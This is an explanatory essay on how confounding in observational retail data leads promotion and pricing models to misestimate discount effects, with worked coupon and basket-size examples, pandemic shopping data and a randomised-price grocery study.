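# Spurious effects learned from confounded data: how a promotion model credits its own promotions with a change in basket size

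## Confounding, and why accurate prediction does not reveal it

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both an action and its outcome, so that the two are correlated even if the action has no effect. It matters for any organisation that trains a model on its own history and then uses the model to decide what to do. A shop's records of its coupons, price cuts and subsequent sales are observational data, meaning that people or systems chose the actions for their own reasons, not at random. Confounding arises when those reasons also affect sales. For example, if a manager always runs promotions before Christmas, promotions and high sales will appear together in the records, but the records alone will not show how much of the extra trade the promotions brought in.

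The manager needs to know the causal effect of a promotion, which is the change in sales it would cause if everything else stayed the same. Christmas is a confounder here because it influences both the decision to promote and the sales. An analyst can adjust for it if the training data include the date. The data might omit other confounders, such as a competitor's closure or a change in who shops at the store, and these are called hidden confounders.

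### A coupon that does nothing

Suppose a shop has 1,000 frequent shoppers, who spend $60 each, and 1,000 occasional shoppers, who spend $30 each. It sends a coupon to 80% of the frequent shoppers and 20% of the occasional ones. The coupon has no effect on anyone.

| | With coupon | Without coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent shoppers | 800 people, $60 each | 200 people, $60 each |
| Occasional shoppers | 200 people, $30 each | 800 people, $30 each |
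| Average spending | $54 | $36 |

Coupon holders spend $18 more than non-holders, but only because the coupons went disproportionately to frequent shoppers. Frequent shoppers spend $60 with or without a coupon, and occasional shoppers spend $30 either way.

Write X = 1 for a shopper with a coupon, X = 0 for one without, and Y for spending. The average among people who happened to hold a coupon is E[Y given X = 1], which is $54. The average that would result if the shop gave everyone a coupon is E[Y given do(X = 1)], where "do" marks an intervention, a value set from outside. Both mix the same $60 and $30, in different proportions:

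E[Y given X = 1] = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54

E[Y given do(X = 1)] = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45

The first line uses the share of frequent shoppers among coupon holders, and the second uses their share among all customers. Withholding the coupon from everyone also gives $45, so the causal effect is zero. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses scurvy to draw the same distinction, between the health of sailors who chose to eat fruit and the health of a crew whose members must all eat it.

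Real records can mislead even about which of two actions is better. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a medical case from the 1980s in which open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who tend to recover with either treatment.

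### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the false effect follows from a short calculation. Let spending be

Y = a + bX + cU + noise,

where U is the confounder, b is the causal effect of X, c is the effect of U, and the noise is unrelated to X. An analyst who has no record of U fits a straight line of Y on X alone. With enough data the slope of that line tends to Cov(X,Y)/Var(X), the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of X. Substituting the equation for Y gives

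Cov(X,Y) = b Var(X) + c Cov(X,U),

and dividing by Var(X) gives

fitted slope = b + c Cov(X,U)/Var(X).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as the slope of the omitted variable on the included one multiplied by the slope of the outcome on the omitted variable.

In the coupon example, U is 1 for a frequent shopper and 0 for an occasional one, so a = 30, b = 0 and c = 30. Half the customers hold coupons, so Var(X) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Four in ten customers are frequent shoppers with a coupon, so Cov(X,U) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The fitted slope is therefore 0 + 30 × 0.15/0.25 = 18, which is the false $18 effect.

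The bias can go in either direction. When the action is a price, economists usually express its effect as a price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent change in price. A shop will overestimate how strongly customers respond to price if it discounts in its busiest weeks, and underestimate it if it discounts whatever is selling badly, because its low prices then coincide with weak demand. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, built the second pattern into a simulation at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Their pricing rule cut an article's price whenever stock looked unlikely to clear by the end of the season, so discounts were deepest when seasonal demand was low.

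### Why a test set does not expose the error

The usual way to check a predictive model is to fit it on part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. This guards against memorising noise but not against confounding, because the same coupon policy produced both parts of the data.

In the coupon example, the wrong model scores better on this check. A model that predicts $54 for holders and $36 for non-holders has a typical error (root mean squared) of $12 on held-back customers. A model that correctly gives the coupon no effect, and so predicts $45 for everyone, has a typical error of $15. The first model predicts better because holding a coupon helps indicate who shops often. If the shop handed out coupons by coin toss, holding one would no longer indicate this, and the first model's typical error would rise to about $17.50 while the second's stayed at $15. *Age Predictors Through the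 Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) traces the problem to the standard training objective, which minimises average error without distinguishing causal from non-causal signals.

No test on the same records could reveal the confounding, because a shop without it could have identical records. Suppose a second shop gives out coupons at random. Four in five customers with a coupon spend $60, as do one in five without, and the rest spend $30. The coupon therefore raises average spending by $18 per customer. Yet the second shop's records match the first's exactly, with 800 coupon holders spending $60 and 200 spending $30, and 200 non-holders spending $60 and 800 spending $30. An effect is identified when the stated assumptions and enough data narrow it to one value, and here both zero and $18 remain possible. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states, "High predictive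 accuracy does not identify a causal effect." *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes two worlds, one where each unit of treatment raises the outcome by one and another where it lowers it by one. A single predictor with no record of the treatment is perfectly calibrated in both.

How much this matters in practice is easiest to measure in simulations, where the true effect is known. In the Zalando simulation, three forecasting models had similar average errors of 10.0, 11.0 and 11.5 in weeks priced by the usual rule. Their errors in the estimated effect of price were 25.0, 89.1 and 45.8. Someone choosing a model by its forecasts would have had little reason to avoid the second, although its estimate of the price effect was by far the worst.

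Schultz and colleagues also ran a test on real sales from cyber week, when Zalando's discounts are unusually deep. For 2022, a conventional forecasting network had a lower error than their causal forecaster (54.73 against 60.00) when the training data included earlier cyber weeks. When those weeks were removed, the conventional network had the higher error (80.03 against 61.48). For 2019, removing them left the two models almost tied. This test mixes the effects of confounding and unfamiliarity, since the networks had been trained on few discounts that deep.

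In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, Iyer (2026) examined whether models that forecast better also evaluate new promotions better. Iyer generated artificial stores in which the true effects of promotions were known, and trained twelve versions of one neural network on each store's history. In stores where merchants had placed promotions at random, the versions that forecast ordinary weeks better also tended to evaluate new plans more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.64 in two kinds of store. In stores where merchants had promoted during weeks of high demand, the correlation fell as low as −0.69, meaning that versions with better forecasts tended to evaluate new plans less accurately. Some of the new plans had deeper price cuts than any in the training data, but unfamiliar prices alone do not explain the reversal, because it did not occur in the stores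 with random promotions, which were tested on the same plans.

The correlation did not reverse in every case. In the same kind of store, it was close to zero when merchants followed demand most closely, and it stayed positive among versions of a decision-tree model. Across all the models together, those that forecast more accurately also evaluated new plans more accurately (correlations of 0.32 to 0.66). Accuracy is still a reasonable way to rule out a bad type of model, but a riskier way to choose the final version.

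A more accurate model can also reduce revenue. On Microsoft's search engine Bing, Bottou and colleagues found that users clicked the second advertisement on a page 7.5% of the time when the top one had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when it had a low one. The likely reason is that people who are shopping click on everything more. Among second advertisements with similar predicted click rates, those shown below a strong top advertisement got fewer clicks. Adding the top advertisement's score to the prediction model would probably make it more accurate, but would also lower the predictions for second advertisements on commercial searches and push some of them into the less visible sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expected a net loss of clicks and revenue, based on their reasoning about the system, but did not measure it.

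More data of the same kind makes matters worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the 2,000 customers are a sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the coupon's apparent effect of $18 runs from about $16.90 to $19.10. With 200,000 customers, it runs from about $17.90 to $18.10, although the true effect is still zero. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, observed the same problem in simulations where the bias came from fitting the wrong shape of curve to recorded confounders. For most of their methods, the intervals contained the true effect less often as the sample grew. At 1,200 observations, intervals from ordinary regression contained it in only 5% of runs.

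### Randomisation and adjustment

Randomisation removes the covariance in the formula. If a coin flip decides who gets a coupon, frequent shoppers are no more likely to receive one than occasional shoppers. Cov(X,U) is then zero, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the sample grows, and the bias term vanishes however large c is. The shop does not need to know what U is, because the coin flip is unrelated to shopping frequency, income and any other potential confounder, known or unknown. The coin flip provides independent variation, meaning changes in the action that are unrelated to every other cause of the outcome.

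However, experiments take time and money. Bottou and colleagues estimated that a typical test of a change to an advertising system takes a couple of months, and they thought that randomising users and advertisers at the same time was probably impossible.

Adjustment works on the records already in hand. The analyst compares people with and without the coupon inside each group, then averages the differences using each group's share of all customers. With many recorded traits, regression or more flexible methods such as double machine learning take the place of the simple table. Weckstein and colleagues list three conditions under which this identifies the average effect:

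- Among people with the same recorded traits, who received the action is unrelated to how they would have fared with it or without it.
- Every such group has some chance of receiving the action and some chance of not receiving it. Had all frequent shoppers received coupons, the shop would have nobody to compare them with.
- The outcome on record for a person is the one that the action they received would produce for them.

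Whether adjustment works usually depends on the first condition, that there are no hidden confounders, and no test on the data can confirm it. An analyst can check the second condition in the data.

Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares the two groups to test how well adjustment works. Careful adjustment for recorded device and user traits recovered the experimental result for a general measure of device performance. But no method did so for the outcome the feature was meant to change. The best estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of that outcome, when the true fall was 43%. Among devices with the feature, the recorded traits predicted this outcome barely better than chance, which suggests that something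 important was not recorded.

Analysts can at least ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. *Long Story Short* (2021) derives limits on the bias from assumptions about that strength. When Young and Dillon applied this kind of analysis, the biased estimate looked robust. A hidden factor would have needed to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both feature use and outcome to bring the effect to zero. For the correct estimate, 1.3% would have been enough. The check measures how far an estimate is from zero, so a large effect can pass it and still be wrong by a quarter.

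### Confounding and shifts in the data

Confounding is a separate problem from changes in the world since training, which people often blame when a model fails. The coupon records could look the same every year and still yield the same false $18. In a plain shift, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. For example, a shop might attract more large families while families of each size spend what they always have. A model that predicts spending from family size would still be right.

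A hidden factor that changes over time can shift both the share of customers with a coupon and the relation between coupons and spending. If the share of frequent shoppers rises from 50% to 80% the following year under the same coupon policy, the share of customers with a coupon rises from 50% to 68%, and average spending rises from $45 to $54. Coupon holders now average about $58.20 and non-holders $45, so the relation between coupons and spending has changed too, although each type of shopper behaves as before. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) separates the outcome for a given action and hidden factor, which stays fixed, from the mix of hidden factors behind each action, which changes. Refitting the model on the second year's data would update its predictions but give a coupon effect of about $13.20, when the true effect is still zero.

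Pooling data from different periods can bias an estimate more than using any one period alone. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments that differed in the average level of a hidden factor. The outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data sloped downwards, and three methods designed to withstand shifts gave similar results. The error can be large. Between the shop's two years, the share of customers with coupons rose by 18 percentage points and average spending rose by $9, so a line through the yearly averages values each coupon at $50. The same error can arise in a promotion model whose records cover months when both promotions and basket sizes increased.

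## A promotion model and a change in basket size

Consider a grocery retailer whose software sets discounts and learns from past sales how they affect basket size, the average amount a shopper spends in one purchase. This is a constructed example with round numbers, not a reported incident. Basket size in dollars, counting goods at their shelf price before any discount comes off, is

basket = 40 + 0.2 × D + 6 × U + noise,

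where D is the average discount on promoted goods, in percentage points, and U is a hidden confounder. U is 0 while households shop as they always have, and 1 once they switch to fewer, larger trips. Each point of discount therefore adds 20 cents to the average basket, and the change in habits adds $6. The retailer's records show discounts and baskets but not habits.

When households change their habits, the retailer doubles its average discount from 5 points to 10 to compete for the bigger trips. The equation gives an average basket for each combination of discount and habits:

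| | 5-point discount | 10-point discount |
|---|---|---|
| Old habits (U = 0) | $41 | $42 |
| Fewer, larger trips (U = 1) | $47 | $48 |

The records contain only the two basket sizes, $41 and $48. Baskets grew by $7 while the discount rose by 5 points, so a before-and-after comparison gives $1.40 a point, seven times the true effect. The higher discount accounted for $1 of the $7, and the change in habits accounted for the other $6. The arithmetic would be the same if the discount and the habits had changed together by chance.

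A regression does only slightly better. Suppose the two periods are equally long, and within each one the discount is a point above its average in half the weeks and a point below in the other half, for reasons unrelated to demand. The variance of D is then 2.5² + 1² = 7.25, and its covariance with U is 1.25. By the omitted-variable formula, the fitted slope is

0.2 + 6 × 1.25/7.25 ≈ 1.23.

The variation within each period is independent, and alone it would give the correct 20 cents. But it makes up only about 14% of the variance in discounts, and the rest comes from the confounded difference between the periods. An analyst who knew exactly when habits changed could compare weeks only within each period. In practice, habits shift over weeks or months, and the retailer may not know that they have shifted.

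The error can make an unprofitable discount look profitable. Suppose the retailer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales as margin, and half of the basket is on promotion, so each point of discount costs about $0.23 per basket, or roughly 1% of that half. To break even, each point must add at least 0.23/0.30, or about $0.77, to the basket. At the estimated $1.23, each point appears to bring in 37 cents of margin, for a profit of 14 cents after the discount. At the true $0.20, it brings in only 6 cents, for a loss of 17 cents.

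The retailer would not see the loss in its accounts, because profit per basket still rises by 95 cents between the two periods. Margin per basket rises by $2.10 and the cost of discounts by $1.15. If the discount had stayed at 5 points, profit per basket would have risen by $1.80. For a chain that sells 100,000 baskets a week, the higher discount costs $85,000 a week.

### Evidence that basket sizes shift

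The Covid-19 pandemic changed basket sizes by about as much as the example assumes. American shoppers spent an average of $49.28 per trip in August 2020, up 19% from $41.38 a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm Catalina in Progressive Grocer's *The New Pandemic Grocery Shopper* (2020). Because they also made fewer trips, 6.7 a month instead of 7.5, their monthly spending rose by only about 6%, from $310 to $330. A model that predicted monthly spending per household would have had a much smaller outside change to mistake for the effect of promotions.

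British households changed their habits in the same way. In *Grocery growth slows and habits change as UK adapts to lockdown*, McKevitt reports figures from the market-research company Kantar for the four weeks to 19 April 2020. Households shopped for groceries 14 times, down from a usual 17, and spent £26.02 per trip, £7 more than a year before. By mid-May, average spending per trip had reached £27.41, nearly 50% above normal according to Kantar's *Grocery growth accelerates as lockdown eases*. Conlin, Harris‐Lagoudakis and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a large grocery chain's own transactions, the kind of data that a promotion model learns from. Customers generally spent more in fewer transactions early in the pandemic.

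These changes had causes that till records do not show. Public Health England's *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on grocery shopping behaviours* (2020) points to restrictions on leaving home, public concern about sharing enclosed spaces, and the closure of restaurants and cafés, which moved meals into the home. *Browsing for food* cites a Dutch study by Baarsma and Groenewegen, which found that each additional COVID-19 hospital admission raised sales per order on a grocery shopping app by 0.31%.

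Total sales sometimes rose while basket size fell. In the week before Britain's first lockdown, the volume of food and drink sold was 43.6% higher than a year earlier, the highest on record. Public Health England found that shoppers made more trips that week but bought less on each one. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, examined the 30 product categories in which demand rose most in the four weeks before lockdown. On average, about 70% of the increase came from more frequent purchases and the rest from larger quantities. Baskets grew once the lockdown began, so an analyst who used the surge in sales to date the change in basket size would have been several weeks too early.

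Unlike in the example, promotions became rarer during the pandemic. Jaravel and O'Connell (2020), in *High‐Frequency Changes in Shopping Behaviours, Promotions and the Measurement of Inflation*, used purchase records from about 30,000 British households. They found that the share of spending that involved no promotion was 5.5 percentage points higher in the first month of lockdown than a year earlier. Grocers had offered fewer promotions to keep products available, according to Kantar's McKevitt in Fruitnet's *UK shoppers shrug off pandemic routines* (2022). The change lasted in Scotland. Between 2019 and 2021, households there made 8.9% fewer trips and total spending rose by 12.7%, while the share of food and drink bought on a price promotion fell by 3.5 points to 23%, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Retail Purchase and Price Promotions 2021 Summary Briefing* (2023).

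A model trained on such data would make the opposite error. Suppose the retailer in the example had cut its discount from 10 points to 5 as households moved to larger trips. Average baskets would have risen from $42 to $47, so a before-and-after comparison would show each point of discount shrinking the basket by $1. The regression would estimate a decrease of $0.83 per point. The model would recommend lower discounts, which is right in this example because the discounts lose money anyway. But if each point added $1 to the basket, and so made a profit, the same confounding would lower the estimate to about −$0.03, and the retailer would abandon a promotion that worked.

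Other events also raise promotions and spending together. Retail Times' *NIQ* (2026), a report on British supermarket data from the research firm NielsenIQ, links the football World Cup to a surge in online and promotional spending. A model with no record of the tournament could credit the promotions with purchases that people made for the matches.

Baskets can also shrink for reasons outside the shop. American grocers sold 1.8% fewer items in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to an analysis by Bain & Company with NielsenIQ. *U.S. Grocery Slowdown Enters New Phase as Stretched Consumers Buy Less* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists the causes Bain identified, including fewer people receiving food aid, a 20% rise in petrol prices in March, and a move to online shopping, where baskets are usually smaller. Among shoppers trying to cut their grocery bills, 49% said they were buying fewer items and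 44% said they were relying more on coupons and promotions. Tight budgets therefore increase the use of promotions and reduce the number of items people buy. A model that measures discounts by the number of coupons redeemed, rather than offered, could estimate that coupons make baskets smaller.

Bain also named GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Gizmodo's *Ozempic Is Quietly Reshaping Our Shopping Habits* describes a study in which households cut their grocery spending by 5.3%, relative to similar households, within six months of a member starting one of these drugs. The researchers could measure this because their household panel recorded who had started the medication, information that supermarket tills don't capture.

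### Adjustment and comparison groups

Sometimes an estimate is so implausible that it reveals confounding. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025), who work for the American home-improvement chain Lowe's, used data from 2019 to 2024 to estimate how sales change when sellers are slow to deal with customers. When they adjusted only for customers' negative perceptions, unresponsive sellers appeared to increase sales. When they also adjusted for out-of-stock items and underperforming products, the estimated effect became negative, as they had expected.

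There is no such warning sign in the promotion model. Retailers expect discounts to increase basket size, and $1.23 a point has the expected sign and a believable size. The retailer also could not repeat Gupta and Surendran's remedy, because it has no record of the factor it would need to adjust for. Loyalty-card data might help by showing how often each household shops. But promotions may also make people shop more often, in which case adjusting for the number of trips would remove part of the effect the retailer wants to measure.

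A comparison group can help even when the confounder remains hidden. In *Channel Choice and Customer Value*, Biswas, Yoganarasimhan and Zhang (2025) studied customers of a Brazilian pet-supplies chain who started buying online. They point out that a before-and-after comparison of these customers would credit the whole difference to buying online, which is right only if nothing else changed over time. So they compared these customers with others who kept buying only in the chain's physical stores.

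The grocery retailer could do the same by leaving the discount at 5 points in some of its stores. Baskets in those stores would rise from $41 to $47 as habits changed, and baskets in the others would rise to $48. The $1 difference, divided by 5 points, gives the true effect of $0.20 per point.

The comparison works only if the outside change affects both groups equally. If habits added $6 to baskets in the high-discount stores but only $4 in the others, the comparison would give $0.60 a point, three times the true effect. Such differences are common. O'Connell and colleagues found that in the weeks before Britain's lockdown, households in the highest socio-economic group bought 54% more than usual in the most affected categories, while those in the lowest group bought 33% more. A retailer that chose its wealthier stores for the higher discount would have credited the discount with part of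 that gap.

Even an unbiased estimate of the change in basket size can overstate what a promotion earns, because some shoppers buy early what they would have bought later. Biswas and colleagues studied customers who first shopped online for Black Friday discounts. Data from customers who had moved online without prompting suggested that the discounts would pay for themselves in 13 months, but they took 39, largely because the Black Friday customers had stocked up during the sale and bought less afterwards. The constructed example assumes that a larger basket today does not reduce later ones.

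### Retraining the model

Retraining means fitting the model again after new data arrive. Whether retraining corrects the $1.23 depends on how the retailer sets discounts in the meantime and which data it keeps.

Suppose first that the retailer keeps all its data, that habits stay at U = 1, and that the discount stays near 10 points with the same one-point variation. Once the records contain nine weeks from after the change for every week before it, the variance of D is 3.25 and its covariance with U is 0.45. The estimate is then

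0.2 + 6 × 0.45/3.25 ≈ 1.03.

The new data have barely changed the estimate, and the model still recommends higher discounts. The old weeks largely determine the slope of the line because they are the only ones with discounts near 5 points. The estimate falls below the break-even figure of $0.77 only when there are about 26 new weeks for every old one. If the records began a year before the change, that would take about 26 years.

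Discarding the old data would solve this problem, provided that the new data contain some variation in discounts. Suppose instead that the retailer fixes the discount at exactly 10 points, perhaps because company policy allows nothing higher. Every basket then averages $48, and two very different lines fit equally well:

- basket = 46 + 0.2 × D, the true relation under the new habits
- basket = 35.66 + 1.23 × D, the line with the false slope

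Both predict $48 at 10 points. If the software updates its general level of sales each week but keeps its old slope because it has no new variation to learn from, it will forecast accurately as long as the discount and the habits stay the same. None of those forecasts depends on the slope, so they don't show that the model has estimated the effect of promotions correctly, though the retailer could reasonably take months of good forecasts as evidence that it has.

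A rise to 15 points would test the false line, which predicts an average basket of $54.17, against the true one, which predicts $49. If average baskets vary by about $2 from week to week for other reasons, a few weeks would be enough to tell the two apart. A retailer that acted fully on the false estimate would discover the error sooner than one whose policy capped it at 10 points, but it would lose another 17 cents per basket for each extra point until then. Even without such a limit, learning can stall if the decision that looks best produces the result the model already predicts.

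Varying the discount does not help if the changes follow demand. Suppose the retailer discards its old data and households alternate between eight weeks of large trips and eight weeks of ordinary ones. The software offers 10 points when baskets are large and 5 when they are small. If it reacts immediately, discounts and habits move together as they did in the original records, and the estimate from the new data is again $1.23. If it reacts a week late, discounts match habits in seven weeks out of eight, and the estimate is about $0.98. Collecting more data under this rule does not correct the estimate, because the rule keeps recreating the correlation.

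The delay between the change in habits and the change in the discount helps separate their effects. When habits change, average baskets jump from $41 to $47 while the discount is still 5 points. A week later the discount rises to 10 points and baskets reach $48. A regression of the weekly change in baskets on the weekly change in discounts would attribute only the last $1 to the discount, which gives the true effect of 20 cents per point. This method would fail if the retailer set discounts from a good forecast of demand, because discounts and habits would then change in the same week.

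The reliable method is to vary the discount at random and train only on the resulting data. Gupta and Surendran reach the same conclusion about hidden confounders in retail, where they recommend creating partial randomisation or finding some that already exists. Suppose the retailer flips a coin each week to choose between 9 and 11 points. The standard error of the estimated slope, its typical error from chance alone, is

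standard error = s/(v√n),

where s is the weekly noise in average baskets, v is how far the discount moves above or below its average, and n is the number of weeks. The false slope and the true one differ by about $1.03. With noise of $2 and v = 1, this difference equals two standard errors after about 15 weeks.

Smaller variations take far longer, because the number of weeks needed is proportional to 1/v². If the retailer varied the discount by only 0.2 points either way, it would need about 375 weeks, or seven years. Many discount systems constantly make small adjustments, so their records may show many changes but contain very little information about the effect of discounts.

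Fifteen weeks is also a minimum. With that much data, the estimate would still fall within two standard errors of $1.23 about half the time, and reducing that to one time in five would take about 30 weeks. Deciding whether discounts pay takes more data than rejecting the false slope, because the retailer must distinguish the true $0.20 from the break-even $0.77. Separating those two values by two standard errors takes about 50 weeks.

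Changes in households' habits during the trial would slow the trial without biasing its estimate. If households spent half the weeks at U = 0 and half at U = 1, the extra variation in baskets would increase the time needed from 15 weeks to about 49, but the estimate would still centre on 20 cents. Varying the discount costs almost nothing, because the retailer saves in weeks at 9 points what it loses in weeks at 11. The greater expense is keeping the average discount at 10 points while the trial runs.

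### When shoppers return to their old habits

The pandemic shift in basket sizes later partly reversed. British households made 13.1% more shopping trips a month in mid-2021 than a year earlier and spent 13.6% less per trip, according to Kantar figures in *Supermarket sales ease as shoppers get back to normal*. In early 2022, Grocery Trader reported that baskets were 10% smaller than a year before. But the BBC's *'Massive shift' in food shopping habits as prices soar* found that households were still shopping less often and spending more per trip than before Covid.

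In the example, what the model learns when customers return to their old habits depends on how the retailer sets its discount. Suppose U falls back to 0 while the discount stays at 10 points. Average baskets drop from $48 to $42, and the model's forecasts become about $6 too high. A manager might conclude that customers have grown tired of promotions, although the discount still adds as much to each basket as before.

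The drop lets the retailer compare 10 points with 5 points under the same habits for the first time. Baskets now average $42 at 10 points and previously averaged $41 at 5 points, which gives the correct effect of $0.20 a point. A regression can't isolate that comparison because it has no data on habits, but its estimate does improve. With three periods of equal length, the estimate falls to $0.71, just below break-even, and it approaches $0.20 as the retailer collects more weeks of data at 10 points under the old habits.

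A partial return would help less. If U fell only to 0.5, baskets would average $45 at the 10-point discount. That is $4 more than the original $41 at 5 points, or $0.80 per point, which is still enough to make the discount look profitable.

Now suppose the retailer cuts the discount back to 5 points just as habits revert, which would be natural if it had raised the discount to compete for larger trips. Average baskets fall from $48 to $41, a drop of $7 for a cut of 5 points, so the before-and-after comparison again gives $1.40 per point. A regression on all three periods gives $1.22, almost the same as before. The records now resemble a successful experiment, in which baskets grew when the retailer raised the discount and shrank when it lowered it. The manager would have even more reason to trust the false effect, and might well bring the higher discount back.

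Delaying the cut by four weeks would have exposed the error. With the discount still at 10 points, baskets would have averaged about $42 during those weeks, but the model predicted about $48. With weekly noise of $2, a four-week average has a standard error of $1, so a $6 gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The later cut would have lowered the average basket by only another $1.

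## A grocery chain that randomised its prices

In the basket-size example, the true effect of a discount was given. A real retailer has to estimate it, usually from scanner data, the till records of what sold and at what price. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, tested whether estimates from such data are accurate. They studied a large grocery chain in the American Midwest that had set some of its prices at random, so they could estimate the price elasticity of the same products twice, once from ordinary price changes and once from random ones.

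The economist Robert LaLonde introduced this kind of test in 1986, when he compared standard estimates of a job-training programme's effect with the results of a randomised trial. eBay has run similar experiments on its search advertising. Fong, Simester and Anderson applied the test to grocery prices in an unpublished 2010 paper, but their random prices covered 192 products at 18 stores in 2009, while their ordinary prices covered 1,969 products at 81 stores between 2003 and 2009. Bray and colleagues point out that elasticities from such different samples would probably differ anyway.

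### How the chain set its prices

The chain has 82 stores in one region and 34 in another. Starting in July 2019, software from the pricing company Eversight set random prices for 409 products at the 82 test stores. The products were butter and other spreads, sweets, several kinds of cheese, facial tissues, pasta and pasta sauce. The 34 control stores priced the same products as usual. Over 35 weeks, the test stores received 389,890 random prices.

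The software set a product's first random price in a store by multiplying its last regular price by a random number, roughly uniform between 0.8 and 0.98 or between 1.02 and 1.2. A $3.00 jar of pasta sauce could move to between $2.40 and $2.94, or between $3.06 and $3.60. At each later review, usually weekly, the software either kept the current price or multiplied it by a new random number. At first it changed prices in 64% of reviews. Later it made larger changes but less often, in 38.5% of reviews. Rises were slightly more likely after cuts, and cuts after rises, which kept prices from drifting to extremes.

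In September 2019, the chain began setting prices in some test stores at the levels the pricing company expected to maximise profit. Bray and colleagues discarded those prices because they were not random, and excluded 2020 from their main estimates to avoid the pandemic. They did not have the company's code, so they looked for signs in the data that the remaining prices weren't random. The first multipliers were unrelated to a product's past revenue or its estimated elasticity, and the later ones had essentially no relation to the previous week's revenue.

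For each product, they then fitted the equation

log(quantity + 0.1) = α + η log(price) + error

separately for each group of stores and each period. The slope η is the price elasticity, and adding 0.1 keeps the logarithm defined on days when the product did not sell. For the test stores during the experiment, they used only the random part of each price, which is its ratio to the last price the chain had chosen for itself.

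### Elasticities before and during the experiment

The table gives the average elasticity across products. The adjusted estimates allow for the extra sales that products tend to have while on promotion.

| | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control stores | −1.63 | −1.97 |
| Test stores | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| Control stores, adjusted for promotions | −1.03 | −1.08 |
| Test stores, adjusted for promotions | −1.17 | −0.32 |

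Only the estimates from the test stores during the experiment use random prices. The difference between an elasticity of −2.05 and one of −0.34 is large enough to reverse a pricing decision. At −2.05, a 10% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 24% and revenue by about 12%. At −0.34, the same cut raises the quantity by less than 4% and lowers revenue by about 7%.

The two groups of stores serve different markets, so comparing −0.34 with −1.97 could confuse the effect of randomisation with a difference between their customers. Bray and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the test stores with the change at the control stores. The estimate rose by 1.71 at the test stores and fell by 0.34 at the control stores, a difference of 2.05. (The numbers 0.34 and 2.05 also appear in the table by coincidence.) Adjusting for promotions reduces the difference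 to 0.89.

This interpretation assumes that the two groups' estimates would have moved together if the chain had not randomised its prices. The earlier data support this assumption. In six successive periods before the experiment, most of them eleven weeks long, the test-store estimate was between 0.28 and 0.87 below the control-store estimate. In the first eleven weeks of random prices it was 2.09 above, and it stayed at least 1.59 above in the next two periods. The same reversal occurred in all nine product categories, though it was much smaller for facial tissues than for pasta sauce.

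More ordinary data did not bring the estimate closer to the experimental one. The control stores kept recording sales at ordinary prices during the experiment, and their average elasticity moved from −1.63 to −1.97. A pricing model retrained on those records would have estimated a higher value for discounts.

An older experiment gave a similar result. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, 2026) reports that in the early 1990s, the Chicago chain Dominick's Finer Foods raised or lowered regular prices by 10% in randomly chosen stores, and sales volume changed by about 3%, an elasticity of about −0.3. Bray and colleagues estimated the corresponding elasticity from Dominick's ordinary prices at about −1.06. The support is weaker than it looks because, as Iyer notes, Abrams, Gui and Hortaçsu later reconstructed the Dominick's experiments and found that some of the published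 price changes did not replicate.

### How confounding could produce the gap

Bray and colleagues give the example of store managers who discount products when seasonal demand is high, because they believe shoppers respond more to prices then. The season is therefore a confounder.

Suppose the true elasticity is −0.34, and a manager cuts a product's price by 20% whenever seasonal demand rises by 44%. The cut alone would raise sales by 8%, but with the season they rise by about 55%. An analyst who compares the two periods would estimate an elasticity of

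−0.34 + log(1.44)/log(0.8) ≈ −0.34 − 1.63 = −1.97,

which is the control stores' figure. The second term is the omitted-variable bias.

Seasonal changes alone probably don't explain a 44% rise in demand with every 20% discount. Stores also promote discounted products in other ways. For example, a manager might move a discounted pasta sauce to an eye-level shelf. Scanner data rarely include shelf positions, so a model would attribute the extra sales from the better position to the price. Bray and colleagues suggest both explanations but call them speculative because their data cannot confirm either.

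### Instrumental variables and other corrections

Economists have long known about this problem and have several methods to correct for it without an experiment. Bray and colleagues tested whether any of the common methods would bring the ordinary estimates close to the experimental ones.

Adjusting for promotions helped most, cutting the difference-in-differences from 2.05 to 0.89. Removing all promotions and using only regular prices gave a similar result, 0.85. More than half of the original gap therefore depends on promotions. Allowing for shoppers who stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards did not close the gap.

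They also ran an event study, which compares sales in the week before each price change with sales in the week after. Seasonal demand usually changes little over two weeks, so this should remove most of its effect, but the gap remained. Seasonal discounting can therefore be the main cause only if managers time price changes almost exactly to jumps in demand. Changes in shelf position and advertising fit this result better, because stores can make them on the same day as the price change.

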